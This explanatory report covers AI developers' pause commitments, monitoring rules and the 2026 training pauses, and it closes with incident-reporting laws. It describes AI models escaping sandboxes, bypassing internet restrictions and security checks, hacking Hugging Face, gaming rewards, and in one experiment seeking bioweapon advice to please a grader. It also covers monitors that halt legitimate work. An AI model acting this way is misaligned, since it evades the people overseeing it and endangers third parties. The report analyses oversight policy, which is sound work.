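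A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI systems doing AI research have roughly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic's other thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by misaligned systems. None is about hacking as such, so a model could be extremely good at breaking into computers without triggering a required delay.

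Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and it says in its current policy that it would "strongly consider" one even where no commitment applies. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. If their case relies heavily on rivals posing similar risks, the board and an oversight trust must also approve it.

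### Fixed commitments and discretion

A company has too little reason to pause if other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose a pause costs the company $100 million and would prevent an accident that does $10 billion of damage, $500 million of which the company would have to pay for. The pause is worthwhile for society if the chance of the accident is above 1%, but for the company only if it is above 20%. Bankers and judges may act too often because they bear little of the harm from a needless report or night in jail, but an AI company bears much of the cost of a needless pause, so we should expect it to pause too rarely unless the law or public anger changes its incentives.

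A commitment made in advance can correct for this. The company decides what is too dangerous before it has an expensive model waiting for release, and outsiders can check whether it kept the commitment.

Anthropic's main objection is that risk depends on the whole industry. It argues that if one company paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is a serious argument against a unilateral pause lasting years, but a much weaker one against a pause lasting weeks, and every company can use it as an excuse. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and still announced on 1 September that its next model would soon be available.

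Another objection is that a heavy penalty for crossing a line discourages people from noticing that they have crossed it. If a test result would halt the company for a year, the staff who interpret the test have a strong reason to call the model safe, and they have room to do so because the tests rarely give a clear answer. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. A company can respond to an uncertain warning in this way without first settling whether the model has crossed the line.

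Detailed rules can also waste effort. Anthropic once required a full round of tests every three months, but found that teams were putting frequency ahead of quality, so it extended the interval to six months.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposes something between the two. She wants companies to take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards instead of delaying for a fixed period, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This seems right, since nobody can know in advance how long a repair will take. But someone still has to set the standard, and a company that sets its own can lower it when the delay becomes expensive.

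### A 30-minute rule for stopping a model

The most complete prescribed response that either company has published applies to single training runs and tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors models and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

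This rule has a trigger, a check, a deadline and named teams, though OpenAI does not say in its post what would allow a paused activity to resume. The rule also makes pausing the default, so if the system raises 40 false alerts a month and staff can clear three-quarters of them in time, they will pause ten harmless activities a month. That may be reasonable if each pause lasts an hour, but not if each lasts a week. OpenAI has not published the number of alerts or pauses.

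The monitoring takes a lot of computing power even if nobody pauses anything. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20% as much as running the monitored models.

### The pauses and withheld releases of 2026

Many of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. The practice tasks and the software around them are called training environments. "None cited" in the table means the company mentioned no rule requiring the decision in its account of it.

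| Case | Warning | Rule | Action | Length | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Flawed training environments were piling up faster than staff could review them | None cited | Froze changes to training environments | About a month | Fix and recertify each flawed environment |
| OpenAI, long-running model | It acted outside its permitted environment | None cited | Paused internal access | Not published | Better results with new safeguards |
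| OpenAI, July and August | Agents broke into another company's systems, and a new model might be Critical | Partly the Preparedness Framework | Paused training of models meant for release, and held back the largest run | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Safer environments, wider monitoring and more evidence of good behaviour |
| OpenAI, Astra | Tests could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Preparedness Framework | Paused work below a new security standard, and later restricted access to hacking abilities | Varied | Each activity meets the standard |
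| Anthropic, July and August | Models entered real computer systems during tests | None cited | Paused hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for most training | New monitoring, plus manual review for some environments |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got past internet restrictions | Unclear | Paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Open-ended | Confidence in additional safeguards |
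| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Probably the safeguards for Critical models | Shelved an October release | Open-ended | Unclear |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. In an internal test, staff told it to post its results only on the company's chat system, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted its results on GitHub. The harm was slight, and other contestants used its method to set new records. In another case, the model got round a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions.

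OpenAI withdrew access and built a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions instead of one action at a time. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and staff judged all the misbehaviour the safeguards missed to be of low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious case of a model getting round the safeguards. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since few people had access and the safeguards may miss the cleverest attempts.

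The new monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it. If the alarm was false, the user can let the model continue. This check takes little effort and is much less drastic than withdrawing the model from everyone.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI immediately paused research use of its most advanced models wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. Starting with a broad pause and narrowing it makes sense when nobody yet knows which activities are safe.

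On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, was Critical in cybersecurity, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's safety framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. The framework set out when OpenAI had to act and when the slowdown could end, but the company still chose which activities to pause and what security standard they had to meet. Eleven days after the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was going to rewrite the framework.

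"Cannot rule out" is a low bar for an alert and could produce many false alarms. This alert turned out to be correct by OpenAI's own criteria, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that further tests put the model at the Critical level. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It also had some evidence that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated hacking tests with tempting shortcuts, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, and a model may behave differently outside a simulation.

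In September, about three weeks after the restart, an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused much of its other work on its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. If the first account is right, OpenAI may have resumed too soon in August, though it is hard to be sure without knowing whether this run had all the new safeguards.

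Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, so a good result for one version evidently did not guarantee the same for the next.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes interventions of very different sizes. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, had begun to game its rewards, so they discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy. In April, the company froze changes to its training environments and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set criteria for when each team could return.

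The summer pauses followed incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems during hacking tests. In three of them, somebody told the model it had no internet access but had left access open by mistake. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen its sandboxes and add real-time monitoring. By 31 August, hacking tests and most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending manual review or better monitoring.

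### Whether any of the pauses was overuse

None of these cases clearly shows overuse. In most of them, a model had already done something it was not supposed to do, and in the Astra case later tests confirmed the warning. But companies have more reason to publicise a pause that followed a real incident than one that followed a false alarm, so the published cases probably make the warnings look more reliable than they are.

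A true warning can still lead to an excessive response. OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no figures. Some of the delayed work was apparently safety research, which OpenAI says it is moving to the new environments first. A pause that delayed this research long enough could make later models more dangerous.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from an Anthropic experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In later simulations the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This makes it plausible that cleaning up training environments in April prevented some harm. The experiment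 doesn't show how much, because Anthropic's ordinary training never consisted entirely of flawed environments.

Overuse seems more likely in the small interruptions that monitoring software makes every day. OpenAI calls its first safeguards for the long-running model "deliberately conservative", and has since adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused task and continue, but a task sent through OpenAI's developer interface stops without that option. Cautious settings may be right for a new model, but no one can judge that until OpenAI publishes how often they stop legitimate work.

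The evidence for the opposite error is stronger. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms and left flawed environments in training too long. It is now making flags harder to dismiss, which should reduce this error but may increase needless repairs. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour as severe as that in the summer incidents. OpenAI had not been monitoring all the training and testing in which its models used tools. It now believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that it had effective safeguards but had not applied them to its research.

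### Duties to report incidents

Some laws now prescribe part of the response to these warnings by requiring companies to tell the authorities. The main ones are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The EU law requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a code of practice sets deadlines for the companies that have signed it.

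| Place | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to get round controls and so materially raises that risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
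| New York, from January 2027 | Incidents similar to those in California | 72 hours |
| EU, under the code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

These duties apply only after an incident, so a company that finds a dangerous ability in a test does not have to report it if nothing has gone wrong. Even after an incident, the duties require only a report. The company still decides whether to keep training the model, though it may decide more carefully if a regulator is about to ask what it did.

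The Hugging Face attack might not count everywhere. It looks like a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, but the agents included an unreleased model, and the EU's duties mainly concern models on the market. In California, an attack that injured nobody would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe. California's law exempts deception in a test designed to provoke it.

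Narrow triggers like these are unlikely to produce the flood of defensive reports that regulators received from banks. A bigger problem is that a company can report only what it notices. A deadline of fifteen days from discovery doesn't help if nobody was monitoring the model, and a company that monitors less will have less to report. OpenAI has asked California to close this gap by requiring developers to monitor their most advanced models for serious incidents during training and testing.
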